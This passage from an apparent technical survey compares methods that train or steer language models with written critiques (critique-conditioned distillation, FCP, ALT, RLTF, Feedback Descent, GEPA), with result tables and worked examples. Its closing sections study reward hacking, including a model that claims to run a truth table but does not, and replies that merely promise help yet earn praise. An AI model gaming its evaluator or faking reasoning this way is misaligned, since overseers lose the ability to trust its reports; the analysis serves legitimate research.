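| Student's own critique | +0.16 / −0.07 | +0.25 / −0.14 | +0.18 / −0.07 |

The reference solution barely affected the teacher at the error, and on the harder mathematics it made the student's continuation slightly more likely. The full critique clearly moved the teacher in the right direction on all three sets. In the logic puzzles, the teacher with the critique had a word such as "Wait" or "But" as its top prediction for 24 per cent of the tokens examined after an error, compared with 8 per cent after sound sentences. With the reference solution, the figure was 5 per cent in both places.

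GPT-5.2 was given the same reference solutions as the teacher, so it had no extra information about the correct answer. Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding a mistake requires a search. A critic can compare the student's steps with the solution as it writes, but a teacher that only assigns probabilities to existing text does not have to make that comparison. Part of GPT-5.2's advantage comes from being far more capable than a 1.7-billion-parameter model. When the student wrote its own critiques with the solution in view, the scores were much weaker, and the 95 per cent intervals for correction on the two mathematics sets include zero.

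The student's critiques often failed for simple reasons. The student quoted text within five sentences of a known error in about 20 per cent of answers, compared with 57 to 67 per cent for GPT-5.2. In one puzzle it listed five "errors" and then said all of them were correct. A larger model, Olmo-3-32B-Think, did better as its own critic. Its critiques scored between +0.40 and +0.54 for location, although their correction score on the logic puzzles was still close to zero.

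Individual answers also vary widely around these averages. With GPT-5.2's full critiques, the location signal had the expected sign in 67 to 75 per cent of answers, but the correction signal had it in only 46 to 56 per cent. In the average, strong corrections in some answers outweigh weak or misdirected ones in others. Training a student on a single answer to each problem would therefore often push it in the wrong direction.

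### What quotes and explanations contribute

Each item in these critiques quoted a faulty passage and then explained the fault. Removing the explanations hardly changed the scores for locating faults but greatly reduced the scores for correcting them. Removing the quotes lowered both. The quotes therefore contribute more than the explanations to locating faults, but less to correcting them.

The division is only partial. An explanation such as "Liam's statement is always true" also shows where to look, so explanations alone still produced location scores of 0.48 to 0.75. On the harder mathematics, quotes and explanations contributed about equally to correction.

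A larger teacher separated location from correction more clearly. When Qwen3-8B scored the same answers given only the quotes, its location scores were between 0.82 and 1.17. Its correction scores were +0.21, −0.22 and +0.03, compared with −0.79, −0.96 and −0.62 when given the full critique. The quotes marked where something had happened in the answer but did little to make the model discourage what came next.

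Copying may be part of the problem, as it was in Kara and Ersoy's experiment. Quoting the student's mistaken words in the teacher's prompt makes them easier to predict. Maniparambil and colleagues found a sign of this when they repeated the measurements on errors that people had marked. For one of two models, a full critique gave a correction score of +0.13, but the score became negative when they left out the tokens the critique had quoted.

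This comparison resembles the same-verdict test because every version of the critique implies that the answer is wrong, but the versions change the teacher's probabilities differently. The placebo also controls for changes that any critique would cause, which the same-verdict test does not do.

### Training on the critiques

Maniparambil and colleagues also ran a small training experiment with critiques. They trained Olmo-3-7B-Instruct for 100 steps on 320 logic puzzles with four to eight characters. In some runs, a critic wrote a critique of each wrong answer from any group that also contained a correct one. Training then applied the teacher's negative signals only to the sentence the critique quoted and the next 50 tokens. RLCSD is an earlier method whose teacher, in this experiment, read a verified solution. The table shows accuracy on 300 larger puzzles, with nine to eleven characters.

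| Training | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.9 |
| GRPO and critiques by GPT-5 mini | 56.4 |
| RLCSD | 56.7 |
| RLCSD and critiques by GPT-5 mini | 60.6 |
| RLCSD and the student's own critiques | 59.3 |

Critiques raised GRPO's score by 5.5 points and RLCSD's by 3.9. The student's own critiques provided two thirds of RLCSD's gain. This is surprising because self-written critiques gave such a weak signal in the scoring experiments with small models. On puzzles of the size used in training, the critiques made little difference. RLCSD scored 74.5 per cent without them, 75.4 with GPT-5 mini's and 73.5 with the student's own.

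None of these runs trained on placebo critiques. The added term also changed which parts of an answer training acted on, by penalising short stretches of wrong answers. Penalising randomly chosen stretches might produce some of the same gain. The scoring experiments show that the content of a critique changes the teacher's signal, and these runs show that adding critiques can improve a student. They don't show that the content caused the improvement.

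An even smaller pilot used four puzzles that Olmo-3-7B-Think had failed to solve in 64 attempts. Training with GRPO alone solved one. Training that turned the model's own critiques into advantages solved two of the other three. But four puzzles and one random seed are too few to show how reliable the method is.

### "Your solution contains errors"

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained students with a substitute for the critique. In its method, CriticOPD, a separate, larger teacher reads the student's wrong answer and the correct final answer, then lists the student's errors. The student keeps its work up to the end of the paragraph containing the last error, reads the critique and writes a new ending. The teacher scores that ending with the critique in its prompt, and training adjusts the probabilities the student gives the ending without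 the critique in its own prompt.

Ordinary on-policy distillation, in which the teacher simply scores the student's original answer, gave Qwen3-1.7B an average accuracy of 50.1 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks. The researchers then varied the message in CriticOPD, with one training run for each version:

| Message after the retained work | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|
| Critique and correct answer | 54.57 |
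| Critique only | 53.72 |
| "Your solution contains errors. Check the previous reasoning and redo it." | 53.11 |
| Correct answer only | 48.67 |

When neither message gave the answer, training with the critique scored only 0.61 points higher than training with the generic message. Scores varied by about half a point between repeated training runs, so this difference could easily be noise. The generic message produced more than four fifths of the critique's improvement over ordinary distillation, a larger share than verdict-only feedback produced in Critique-GRPO.

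But the generic message replaced only the wording of the critique. The teacher still listed the errors, and the last one still determined where the student restarted. A student that restarts just after its last mistake and is told that something is wrong already has a rough indication of where the mistake is. The comparison therefore tests what the critique's wording adds once the teacher has chosen the restarting point. To measure the teacher's full contribution, the researchers would also have to choose that point without the teacher.

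A student given only the correct answer did worse than one trained with ordinary distillation. The researchers suggest that a student that can see the answer writes toward it without fixing the derivation, and so learns to state answers it hasn't worked out. Answers did less harm in Tian and colleagues' experiments, where only the teacher could see them and the student had to write without help.

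### Better token signals and better policies

CriticOPD also shows that a token signal can improve greatly without a matching improvement in the student. At 132 points where a student had gone wrong, the paper compares a continuation that corrected the error with one that built on it. The teacher's scores favoured the correction by 0.24 per token without the critique and by 1.47 with it. Yet removing the critique from the teacher's scoring during training lowered the student's final accuracy by only 1.19 points.

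Other measurements of the teacher's signal have predicted training results just as unreliably. Tian and colleagues found that full solutions moved the teacher's initial probabilities further from the student's than any other context did, at every model size, but full solutions trained the best students only at 1.7B. In the AMPLE-MATH experiments, teachers lowered the probability of words such as "wait" and "check", which often begin a correction. When Zhang and colleagues relaxed the loss on those words, students used them about as often as before.

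There are good reasons for the gap. All tokens share the same weights, so an update meant for one word also changes others. The student's answers change during training, and a teacher that responded well to the original mistakes may respond badly to new ones. The proofs behind DistIL also show that a step towards a better teacher can lower the student's expected reward. The content of a critique can therefore matter through the teacher's scores only if the signal responds to it, but that response doesn't guarantee a better policy.

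The available controls settle different parts of the question:

| Comparison | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Another problem's solution in training | Whether the gain needs the matching solution | Whether a matching critique would add more |
| No reference in training | How much distillation achieves by itself | Why it helps, if the modes differ |
| Reference solution or step-aligned critique | Which package trains the better student | Whether content, wording or the critic's ability made the difference |
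| Another answer's critique, for scoring only | Whether content changes the token signal | Whether the student improves |
| Generic message in training | What the critique's words add | What choosing the restarting point adds |

The missing experiment would train otherwise identical students on real critiques and on critiques of other answers, with several runs of each. A third group could receive critiques of the right answer with the explanations swapped between errors, which would keep the verdict and the quotes but make the reasons wrong. If all three groups did equally well, the explanations would not be helping the students learn, however clearly they changed the teacher's scores. The critiques would add only modestly to the training time. Maniparambil and colleagues found that having the student write its own critiques took about 6 per cent of the time for each training step, and a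 placebo group could reuse existing critiques.

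## FCP and RLTF, where the model conditions on critiques or predicts them

In SDPO, only the teacher's prompt includes the critique. In *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead put the critique in the prompt of the model that writes the answers. Their feedback-conditional policy (FCP) learns which answers receive which critiques, and a user then asks it for an answer that would receive praise. Reinforcement learning from text feedback (RLTF), a later approach, trains the model either to match, on its first attempt, a revision made after a critique or to predict the critique.

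### Learning which answers draw which critiques

FCP starts with a reference policy's answers and a critic's comment on each. It places the comment before the prompt, between two special markers, and fine-tunes the model to produce the answer that drew the comment:

$$L = -\log \pi(y \mid x, c).$$

Training treats good and bad answers the same way. If the library summary with the invented £2 million figure received the complaint "The article gives no figure for the savings", training makes that summary more likely when the prompt contains that complaint. To get a good summary, the user puts praise in the prompt instead of the complaint.

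Given enough data and a flexible enough model, the result is the posterior from Bayes' rule,

$$q(y \mid x, c) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)\,p(c \mid x, y')},$$

where $p(c \mid x, y)$ is the probability that the critic writes $c$ about answer $y$. Suppose the critic writes "Good summary" about 60 per cent of good summaries and 15 per cent of each bad kind. It writes "Every figure is in the article" about 30 per cent of good summaries, 30 per cent of those that omit the name, and 1 per cent of those with an invented figure. With the reference probabilities from the first section, the posteriors are:

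| Summary | Reference policy | Given "Good summary" | Given "Every figure is in the article" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Invented figure | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Missing name | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Generic praise leaves the two kinds of bad output in their original ratio of five to three, as a pass-or-fail reward did. Specific praise nearly eliminates invented figures, but it makes missing names more common because the critic's comment doesn't rule them out.

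Luo and colleagues show that, for a favourable critique $c^+$, the posterior is the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is the KL-penalised objective with $\beta = 1$ and the reward $\log p(c^+ \mid x, y)$. The phrase "without scalar rewards" in the FCP paper's title is true of the procedure, which never computes this logarithm. Nobody could compute it for a human critic, because we can collect a person's comments but not the probability of each one. Maximum likelihood needs only the comments. But the policy that FCP aims for is still the optimum of a scalar reward that depends on how the praise is worded.

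### What generic praise leaves out

The posterior over answers given praise $c^+$ depends on the critic only through $p(c^+ \mid x, y)$, the probability that the critic gives that praise to answer $y$. If two critics write "Good summary" equally often about every possible answer, the posteriors given "Good summary" are identical, even if one critic explains each rejection and the other just writes "Bad summary". With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the reasons in negative critiques would therefore have no effect on the answers that users see.

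Each update still passes the same-verdict test, because a different reason changes the prompt and so the gradient. But both updates raise the probability of the same faulty answer, and nothing in the loss directly lowers that answer's probability when the prompt contains praise. The model has to generalise from one condition to the other. Luo and colleagues hope it will do this as image generators do, which can draw a surfing banana after training on separate captions about bananas and surfers. A model that has seen "correct but verbose" and "concise but wrong" might similarly learn to be correct and concise.

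FCP's measurements suggest that the model uses the feedback in its prompt. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, FCP solved 68.5 per cent when the prompt contained wholly positive feedback and 17.1 per cent when it contained wholly negative feedback. The share of answers with code was 22.7 per cent when the prompt contained praise and 74.3 per cent when it contained a critique mentioning superfluous code. The feedback therefore conveys more than one bit of information, at least about style.

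The feedback contains little about particular mistakes, however. The critic was GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. Its instructions for the summary used in training allowed only adjectives and adverbs as descriptions and prohibited any mention of where the answer went wrong or how to improve it. A typical summary describes an answer as correct but verbose and not rigorous enough. These summaries contain several verdicts but hardly any reasons in the sense used here, so the experiments can't show what FCP would do with a critique that identifies the faulty step.

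### FCP against GRPO and rejection sampling

After the initial training, FCP has a second stage, which Luo and colleagues call bootstrapping. The model answers new prompts conditioned on favourable critiques drawn from a pool. The critic then critiques those answers, and the model trains on each answer paired with its new critique instead of the original one, even if the new critique is unfavourable.

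The comparison used Qwen2.5-7B as the base model. The alternatives included rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains only on correct answers, and GRPO, which used a score from 0 to 10 that GPT-5-nano gave in the same response as its comments. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics tests and three tests of general reasoning.

| Training | Mathematics, % | General reasoning, % |
|---|---|---|
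| None | 27.0 | 38.7 |
| Rejection sampling | 30.4 | 44.6 |
| FCP, first stage only | 28.8 | 43.5 |
| GRPO | 38.4 | 43.9 |
| Rejection sampling, then GRPO | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| FCP with bootstrapping | 38.7 | 47.8 |

FCP matched the best scalar methods but did not clearly beat them. Two of the mathematics tests have 30 problems each, so one more correct answer on either would raise the five-test average by 0.67 points, more than twice FCP's lead over GRPO.

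Luo and colleagues describe FCP as working without verifiers, scalar conversion or data filtering, but their experiment used some of each. They discarded problems on which all eight sampled answers were right or all were wrong, then picked one right and one wrong answer to each remaining problem. They gave the critic the correct final answer and used its numerical scores to decide which comments went into the pool of positive comments. Scores and correctness checks therefore helped choose the data for the policy update, although the update itself contains no score.

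In a lighter setup used to test different kinds of critique, FCP averaged 35.3 per cent on mathematics. Comments in the style of an ordinary user, such as "That looks right to me", lowered the average to 32.8. This version still achieved about 70 per cent of the improvement over the untrained model, although its comments expressed little more than satisfaction or confusion. Drawing a different favourable comment for each answer, instead of one for all the answers to a prompt, gave 34.1. Making four updates per batch of answers instead of one raised the average to 38.7, so this routine training choice mattered more than the style of the critique.

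None of these versions conditioned on just "correct" or "incorrect", a control that would show directly how much FCP gains from information beyond a one-bit label. The results with user comments suggest that the label alone might do fairly well.

### ALT, an earlier version with fixed phrases

*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) had already trained models in much the same way. Its method, ALT, samples answers, attaches a text label to each, and fine-tunes the model to produce the answers given the labels. From the second round on, the model is given the most favourable label when it generates new answers. The loss can also include a KL penalty and a term that encourages varied output.

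In two of ALT's tasks, the labels came from a scalar. To make GPT-2 less toxic, ALT sorted the model's text into five bands by an automatic toxicity score and labelled them from "Lowest Toxicity" to "Maximum Toxicity". An earlier method, Quark, also uses five bands but marks them with new tokens that have no prior meaning for the model. On a scale from 0 to 1, the most toxic of 25 continuations scored, on average, 0.148 with Quark and 0.082 with ALT. In summarisation, GPT-4 preferred ALT's summaries to PPO's half the time and Quark's to PPO's 36 per cent of the time.

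The phrases told the model nothing about an answer that Quark's tokens didn't, since both recorded one of five bands. Words can evidently help because a pretrained model already knows what "toxicity" means. This advantage has nothing to do with reasons. (ALT's reported 62 per cent reduction in toxicity relative to PPO is less reliable, because the PPO figure came from an older version of the scoring service. Quark's own score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 when Abadal Lloret and colleagues rescored it.)

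ALT stopped working when it used free-form comments from GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of fixed phrases. GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to those of the starting model 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. The ALT paper suggests that the comments may have been too inconsistent, since GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes contradicted itself about the same summary. FCP's results with a newer critic and a larger policy suggest that free-form comments can work, but FCP's comments were also shorter and more uniform than open-ended criticism.

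ALT also shows that a model can learn to write largely the same kind of reply whatever label it is given. In a dialogue task, GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled replies as harmful, or as harmless with one of three degrees of helpfulness. After 20 rounds, Abadal Lloret and colleagues replaced the usual condition, "Harmless and very helpful", with "Harmful". The share of replies rated harmless and very helpful fell only from 65.1 to 60.0 per cent, and the share rated harmful rose only from 11.6 to 15.1 per cent.

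FCP's much larger swing, from 68.5 to 17.1 per cent, may not contradict this. Luo and colleagues probably measured it before bootstrapping, because 68.5 is close to the 68.7 per cent that FCP scored on MATH500 before that stage and well below the 76.5 it scored afterwards. Bootstrapping samples only responses conditioned on praise, as ALT does, and might weaken the effect of the condition in the same way.

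### Training the first attempt on the revision

In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) use critiques during training but test the model without them, because chatbot users want a good first answer and usually have no critic to help. During training, the model writes an attempt $y$, a critic comments on it, and the model writes a revision $z$ with the attempt and the comment in its prompt. Rewarding both $y$ and $z$ with ordinary reinforcement learning may not improve the first attempt, because the model can learn to rely on the comment.

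Their first method, RLTF-SD (for self-distillation), trains the policy to produce the revision from the original prompt alone. Like ILF, it turns critiques into rewritten answers, but it weights each revision by an advantage. For $N$ attempts and their revisions,

$$A_i = R(x, z_i) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R(x, y_j), \qquad g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\,\nabla\log\pi(z_i \mid x),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $g$ is the direction of the update. Training adds this to the usual reinforcement-learning updates for both attempts.

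The baseline is the average reward of the first attempts. If four attempts fail and all four revisions succeed, each revision gets an advantage of 1. GRPO would instead subtract the revisions' own average, which makes all four advantages zero, so the policy would learn nothing from critiques that worked every time. If the revisions also fail, every advantage is zero, as in Critique-GRPO.

The revision is sampled with the critique in the prompt, but the update trains the policy to produce it without the critique. An exact correction would multiply each term by $\pi(z \mid x)/\pi(z \mid x, y, c)$. This ratio is a product over tokens, so small differences compound in a long answer. If each of 300 tokens is 2 per cent less likely without the critique, the weight is about 0.002, and if each is 2 per cent more likely, it is about 380. A few revisions would then dominate each update. Song and colleagues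 leave the correction out, accepting some bias for more stable training, and this worked better than clipping the ratio.

Dropping the correction also lets the critique's reasons affect the average update. With the exact weight, the expected update equals the gradient of the ordinary reward for first attempts, whatever the critiques contain, as long as the revising policy can produce every answer the first-attempt policy can. Critiques would still affect which revisions are sampled, but these effects would average out. Without the weight, training favours the revisions that the critique made common. RLTF-SD then passes the same-verdict test in expectation as well as in single updates, whenever different reasons lead to different revisions with non-zero advantages.

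As in RLSD, the feedback stops mattering once every answer earns full reward.

### Predicting the critique

The other method, RLTF-FM (for feedback modelling), trains the policy to write the critic's comment as well as to answer. Its objective is

$$\max_\pi\; J(\pi) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\pi(c \mid x, y)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected reward over both attempts and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the prediction loss. The policy makes the prediction under a separate prompt that asks for a critique.

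This loss passes the same-verdict test more directly than any other method considered so far, because training makes the text of the reason itself more likely. But the update trains the model as a critic. A model could learn to write "The article gives no figure for the savings" whenever it sees the invented £2 million, and still put £2 million in 60 per cent of its own summaries. This is possible because the probability of a critique given an answer is separate from the probability of the answer.

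But the two behaviours share weights, so features that help the model recognise an invented figure may also help it avoid one. Song and colleagues support this idea with a simplified theory of early training. If only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeed, a pass-or-fail reward needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate even one component of the gradient, or about 100 attempts at a success rate of 1 per cent. A critique supplies a training signal for every attempt, including failures. Under their assumptions, predicting critiques also moves the weights in directions that the reward barely affects. Their theorem only measures how far the weights move, and they state that they do not prove an improvement in reward.

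In a test of critique fine-tuning, Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B only to predict the short comments they had used for FCP, with no reward for good answers. Its average on the mathematics tests fell from 27.0 to 9.1 per cent. Critique fine-tuning has worked well with detailed critiques, but this result shows that learning to criticise doesn't guarantee better answers.

A model can act on its predictions by criticising itself when it answers. Song and colleagues had models trained with RLTF-FM critique and revise their own answers for up to five rounds. These models improved more through self-criticism than models trained with rewards alone, including models rewarded for self-critiques when the revision succeeded. Most of the gain came in the first few rounds.

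### Results on puzzles, mathematics and stories

Song and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the critic. The table shows scores for first attempts, which the trained model wrote without any critique. The puzzle and mathematics scores are percentages correct. In the last two rows, a language model judge scored the attempts out of 10.

| Test | Before training | GRPO, one attempt | GRPO, two attempts | RLTF-SD | RLTF-FM |
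|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500, trained on DAPO | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| MATH500, trained on DeepMath | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| LitBench, stories | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

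Both methods beat GRPO in every row, by a wide margin on two of the puzzles and by much less in mathematics. On Binary Matrix, ordinary GRPO with two attempts gained almost as much as either new method, an exception to the claim that training on two attempts doesn't help the first attempt.

To test whether the reasons mattered, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a sentence saying only whether the previous answer was correct. RLTF-SD did worse with this sentence on both Knights and Knaves and MATH500. The replacement keeps the verdict and removes the reason, so the experiment is close to the same-verdict test, but applied to the trained policy instead of a single update. It is also stronger evidence than the CriticOPD comparison, where the generic message came with a restarting point that a critic had chosen.

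But these critiques often include solutions as well as reasons. In a published example from Shortest Path, the model's answer is that no route exists through a small grid. The critique identifies a valid move that the model missed, then lists every remaining cell on the way to the destination. The revision copies the route. Some of the gain over "incorrect" may therefore come from answers supplied by a much larger model. Testing critiques that locate the mistake but leave out the solution would separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the answers.

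### When earning praise is gaming

A policy that writes answers likely to draw praise is doing what FCP trains it to do. Whether this counts as success depends on why the critic praises the answers. If the critic writes "Good summary" in response to confident wording as well as accuracy, a policy can get that comment by being accurate or just by sounding confident.

As in ILF, repeated rounds can amplify an evaluator's mistakes. Suppose every round of bootstrapping uses the same favourable critique and the model fits its data perfectly. Each round then multiplies the policy by $p(c^+ \mid x, y)$ again, so after $n$ rounds, counting the initial training as the first,

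$$\pi_n(y \mid x, c^+) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,p(c^+ \mid x, y)^n.$$

This is the optimum for the same reward with $\beta = 1/n$, so repeated rounds have the same effect as weakening the KL penalty. In the library example, the probability of a good summary rises from 0.50 after one round to 0.94 after three. Suppose one answer in a thousand is wrong but so confident that the critic calls it a good summary 90 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for good summaries. The confident wrong answers become more common than the good ones in round 14. New comments don't prevent this, because the critic praises most of these answers each time it sees them.

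In real training, the fit is less perfect and the praise varies, but Luo and colleagues observed a similar feedback loop. When the pool of praise included comments about conciseness, answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable. The critic's feedback may still have been accurate, since a very short answer is concise, but the policy was meeting a condition that was a poor guide to solving problems. Removing comments about length from the pool reversed the trend, but someone had to notice the trend and know which comments to remove.

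They also report that GPT-5-nano's scores for FCP's answers fell behind its scores for GRPO's, while accuracy stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that FCP avoids reward hacking. The result suggests that FCP optimizes the critic's score less strongly. But GRPO's accuracy also held up, so this experiment showed no visible harm from GRPO's higher scores that FCP could have avoided.

ALT's dialogue model gives a clearer example of a critic's mistakes. The critic, GPT-3.5 Turbo, sometimes rated a reply as very helpful when the assistant had only said it would be glad to help, or had claimed to include a video. ALT then trains the model to write such replies when given the most favourable label. A critic that checked whether the reply answered the user's question would have labelled them differently.

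RLTF-SD rewards results, so a policy can exploit it only by fooling the checker or judge that supplies the reward. In a published Knights and Knaves example, a critic tells the model to test assumptions with truth tables and look for contradictions. In its revision, the model announces a truth table and a contradiction test but carries out neither, then gives an answer that happens to satisfy all five characters' statements. As with Critique-GRPO, a checker that looks only at the answer would give the revision full credit, and RLTF-SD would make all 14 steps of empty reasoning more likely.

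## Feedback Descent and GEPA, where critiques change text instead of weights

Feedback Descent and GEPA use critiques to rewrite a piece of text, such as a prompt, a program or the written formula of a molecule, without changing a model's weights. A language model reads the critiques and proposes a new version based on them, which each method then keeps or rejects using a comparison or a score.

### One step of Feedback Descent

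*Feedback Descent* (Lee, Boen and Finn, 2025) describes a loop with an evaluator and an editor. The evaluator compares a new candidate with the best one so far, picks a winner, and writes down why it won and what to improve. The editor, a language model, reads the current best candidate and all the reasons collected so far, then writes another candidate. If the new candidate wins, it becomes the current best. If it loses, the old one stays, but the reason for the loss is still added to the history.

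One of their tasks is to design small molecules that bind to a given protein. The score is

$$s = -V - 10\,(1 - Q),$$

where $V$ is a simulation's estimate of binding (more negative means stronger) and $Q$, between 0 and 1, measures how much the molecule resembles a drug.

Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*, a post about the method, compares two molecules for ADRB1, a protein that some heart drugs block. The first has $V = -6.8$ and $Q = 0.824$ and scores about 5.04. The second, the drug metoprolol, has $V = -7.1$ and $Q = 0.714$ and scores about 4.24. The scores show only that the first molecule is better. The evaluator's fuller report shows that the first molecule lacks a basic amine, a chemical group that helps metoprolol attach to the protein. The post suggests keeping the first molecule's ring structure and adding a basic amine.

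Suppose the editor does this, and the new molecule has $V = -7.6$ and $Q = 0.80$. It scores 5.6 and becomes the new best. If the added group instead lowers $Q$ to 0.70, the molecule scores 4.6 and doesn't replace the current best, even though the editor followed the critique exactly.

Here the same-verdict test applies to the next piece of text instead of a weight update. Another critic might also prefer the first molecule but complain that it dissolves poorly in water. The editor would probably try a different change, so the reason matters even though the verdict is the same.

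### Whether the reasons improve the molecules

Lee and colleagues ran the loop for 1,000 steps on each of six proteins, showing the editor the ten best molecules so far. The table gives the average score of the best molecules found.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Feedback Descent | 9.91 |
| Bayesian optimisation on molecular graphs | 9.46 |
| REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method | 8.90 |
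| Feedback Descent with only better-or-worse verdicts | 8.17 |
| Independent samples with no feedback | 8.13 |
| Feedback Descent with reasons from other molecules | 7.81 |

For three of the six proteins, Feedback Descent found molecules that beat the best of the 260,155 in a reference database. Stanford AI Lab reports that Feedback Descent needed 3.8 times fewer docking simulations than REINVENT.

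The last row is a placebo control, which the critique-training experiments lacked. Shuffling the reasons kept their form but made them irrelevant, and the advantage disappeared. A language model judge also found that new molecules followed the real feedback more closely than scrambled feedback in 81 per cent of 400 comparisons.

The size of the benefit is less certain. One protein, ADRB1, accounts for almost half of the gap between full feedback and bare verdicts. In a separate test on three proteins, shuffling a quarter of the reasons hurt results more than shuffling half for two of the proteins, which suggests a lot of noise. The feedback also included measured properties and similar known compounds, so the editor received new facts as well as explanations.

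Lee and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for why reasons should help. Suppose a critique points, on average, in the direction $\alpha\nabla r$, where $\nabla r$ is the direction in which quality $r$ rises fastest, and its relative noise is at most $\sigma^2$. Each step then multiplies the expected distance from the best possible quality by at most

$$1 - \frac{\mu\,\alpha^2}{L\,(\alpha^2+\sigma^2)},$$

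where $\mu$ and $L$ describe the shape of $r$. The number of dimensions $d$ does not appear. With random sampling, the remaining gap shrinks only as $N^{-2/d}$ after $N$ samples, so in 20 dimensions halving it takes about 1,000 times as many samples. If the reasons are irrelevant, $\alpha$ is zero and the formula promises no progress. But the argument assumes that critiques point the right way, and its comparison is with blind search. Reinforcement learning also estimates a direction from its scores.

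### One step of GEPA

*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Genetic-Pareto (GEPA), a method that rewrites the prompts of systems that call a language model one or more times. One such system answers questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. It searches once, summarises what it found, and searches again. The initial prompt for the second search is little more than an instruction to produce a query from the question and the summary.

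Suppose a system has to find the population of an archipelago, but its first search finds only a small parish there. Its second query repeats the question and finds nothing new. GEPA gives a language model the system's prompt, a trace of its steps, the score and feedback naming the article the system still has to find. The model reflects on what went wrong and adds a rule to the prompt to search for the wider region. GEPA's published prompt contains such a rule, with "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as a sample query.

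GEPA then runs the old and new prompts on the same three training questions. If the new prompt gets two right and the old one gets one, the new prompt joins a pool of candidates and GEPA scores it on 300 validation questions. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

GEPA also uses scores to choose which prompt to edit next. Suppose prompt A solves only the first of three validation questions, and prompt B solves only the other two. A method that always edits the best prompt would choose B. GEPA chooses A a third of the time because only A solves the first of the three questions. On four tasks, GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.4 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.1 points for always editing the best prompt.

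### Results against reinforcement learning

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3-8B. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts per task. Scores are percentages.

| Task | Before | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-article questions | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
| HoVer, checking claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
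| PUPA, protecting private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA's largest leads came on the two search tasks, where its feedback named the missing documents and GRPO received only a score. The comparison therefore combines two differences, because GEPA received more information and also stored what it learned in text instead of weights. GRPO also trained only a small set of added weights, although a similar gap remained when all the weights were trained on a version of HoVer.

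Feedback Descent also beat GRPO on the four tasks other than mathematics. According to the paper's abstract, it outperforms GEPA too, but each method won four of the eight comparisons across four tasks and two models.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, came closer to isolating the effect of the feedback. They used GEPA to improve the prompts of an agent that searches documents and writes cited reports. The reward was zero for a wrong answer and otherwise depended on the quality of the citations. In one version, the reflecting model saw separate feedback on each part of the reward, with comments on the weakest citations, and in another it saw only the total. The detailed feedback raised the reward on unseen topics by 0.075, while the total alone lowered it by 0.021. Each version was run only twice, so the direction of this result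 is more reliable than its size.

### What the acceptance step lets through

GEPA also searches for a bad prompt if the score rewards one. When Agrawal and colleagues reversed the score, GEPA found a prompt that cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME-2025 from 76 to 10 per cent. The prompt mixed trivia about honey, the Nile and dolphins into otherwise normal instructions, and GPT-5 Mini ended most answers with the placeholder from the required format instead of a number.

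A more common problem is that the score is right on average but noisy. In Lumer and colleagues' main run, the best prompt raised the reward by 0.202 on 24 validation tasks but by only 0.079 on 500 tasks about other topics. Nearly half of the prompt's words were training questions paired with their answers. GEPA's standard instructions may contribute to this, because they include a direction for the reflecting model to record niche facts about the task.

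Surprisingly, the memorised answers did not raise the score. The prompt gained 0.090 on the questions they came from, about the same as on unseen topics. Lumer and colleagues instead blame selection from a small, noisy sample, and a rough calculation supports them. Rewards on individual tasks have a standard deviation of about 0.29, so an average over 24 tasks has a standard error of about 0.06. If seven equally good prompts had independent errors of this size, the top scorer would look about 0.08 better than it was. The selected prompt scored 0.093 higher in validation than on unseen topics.

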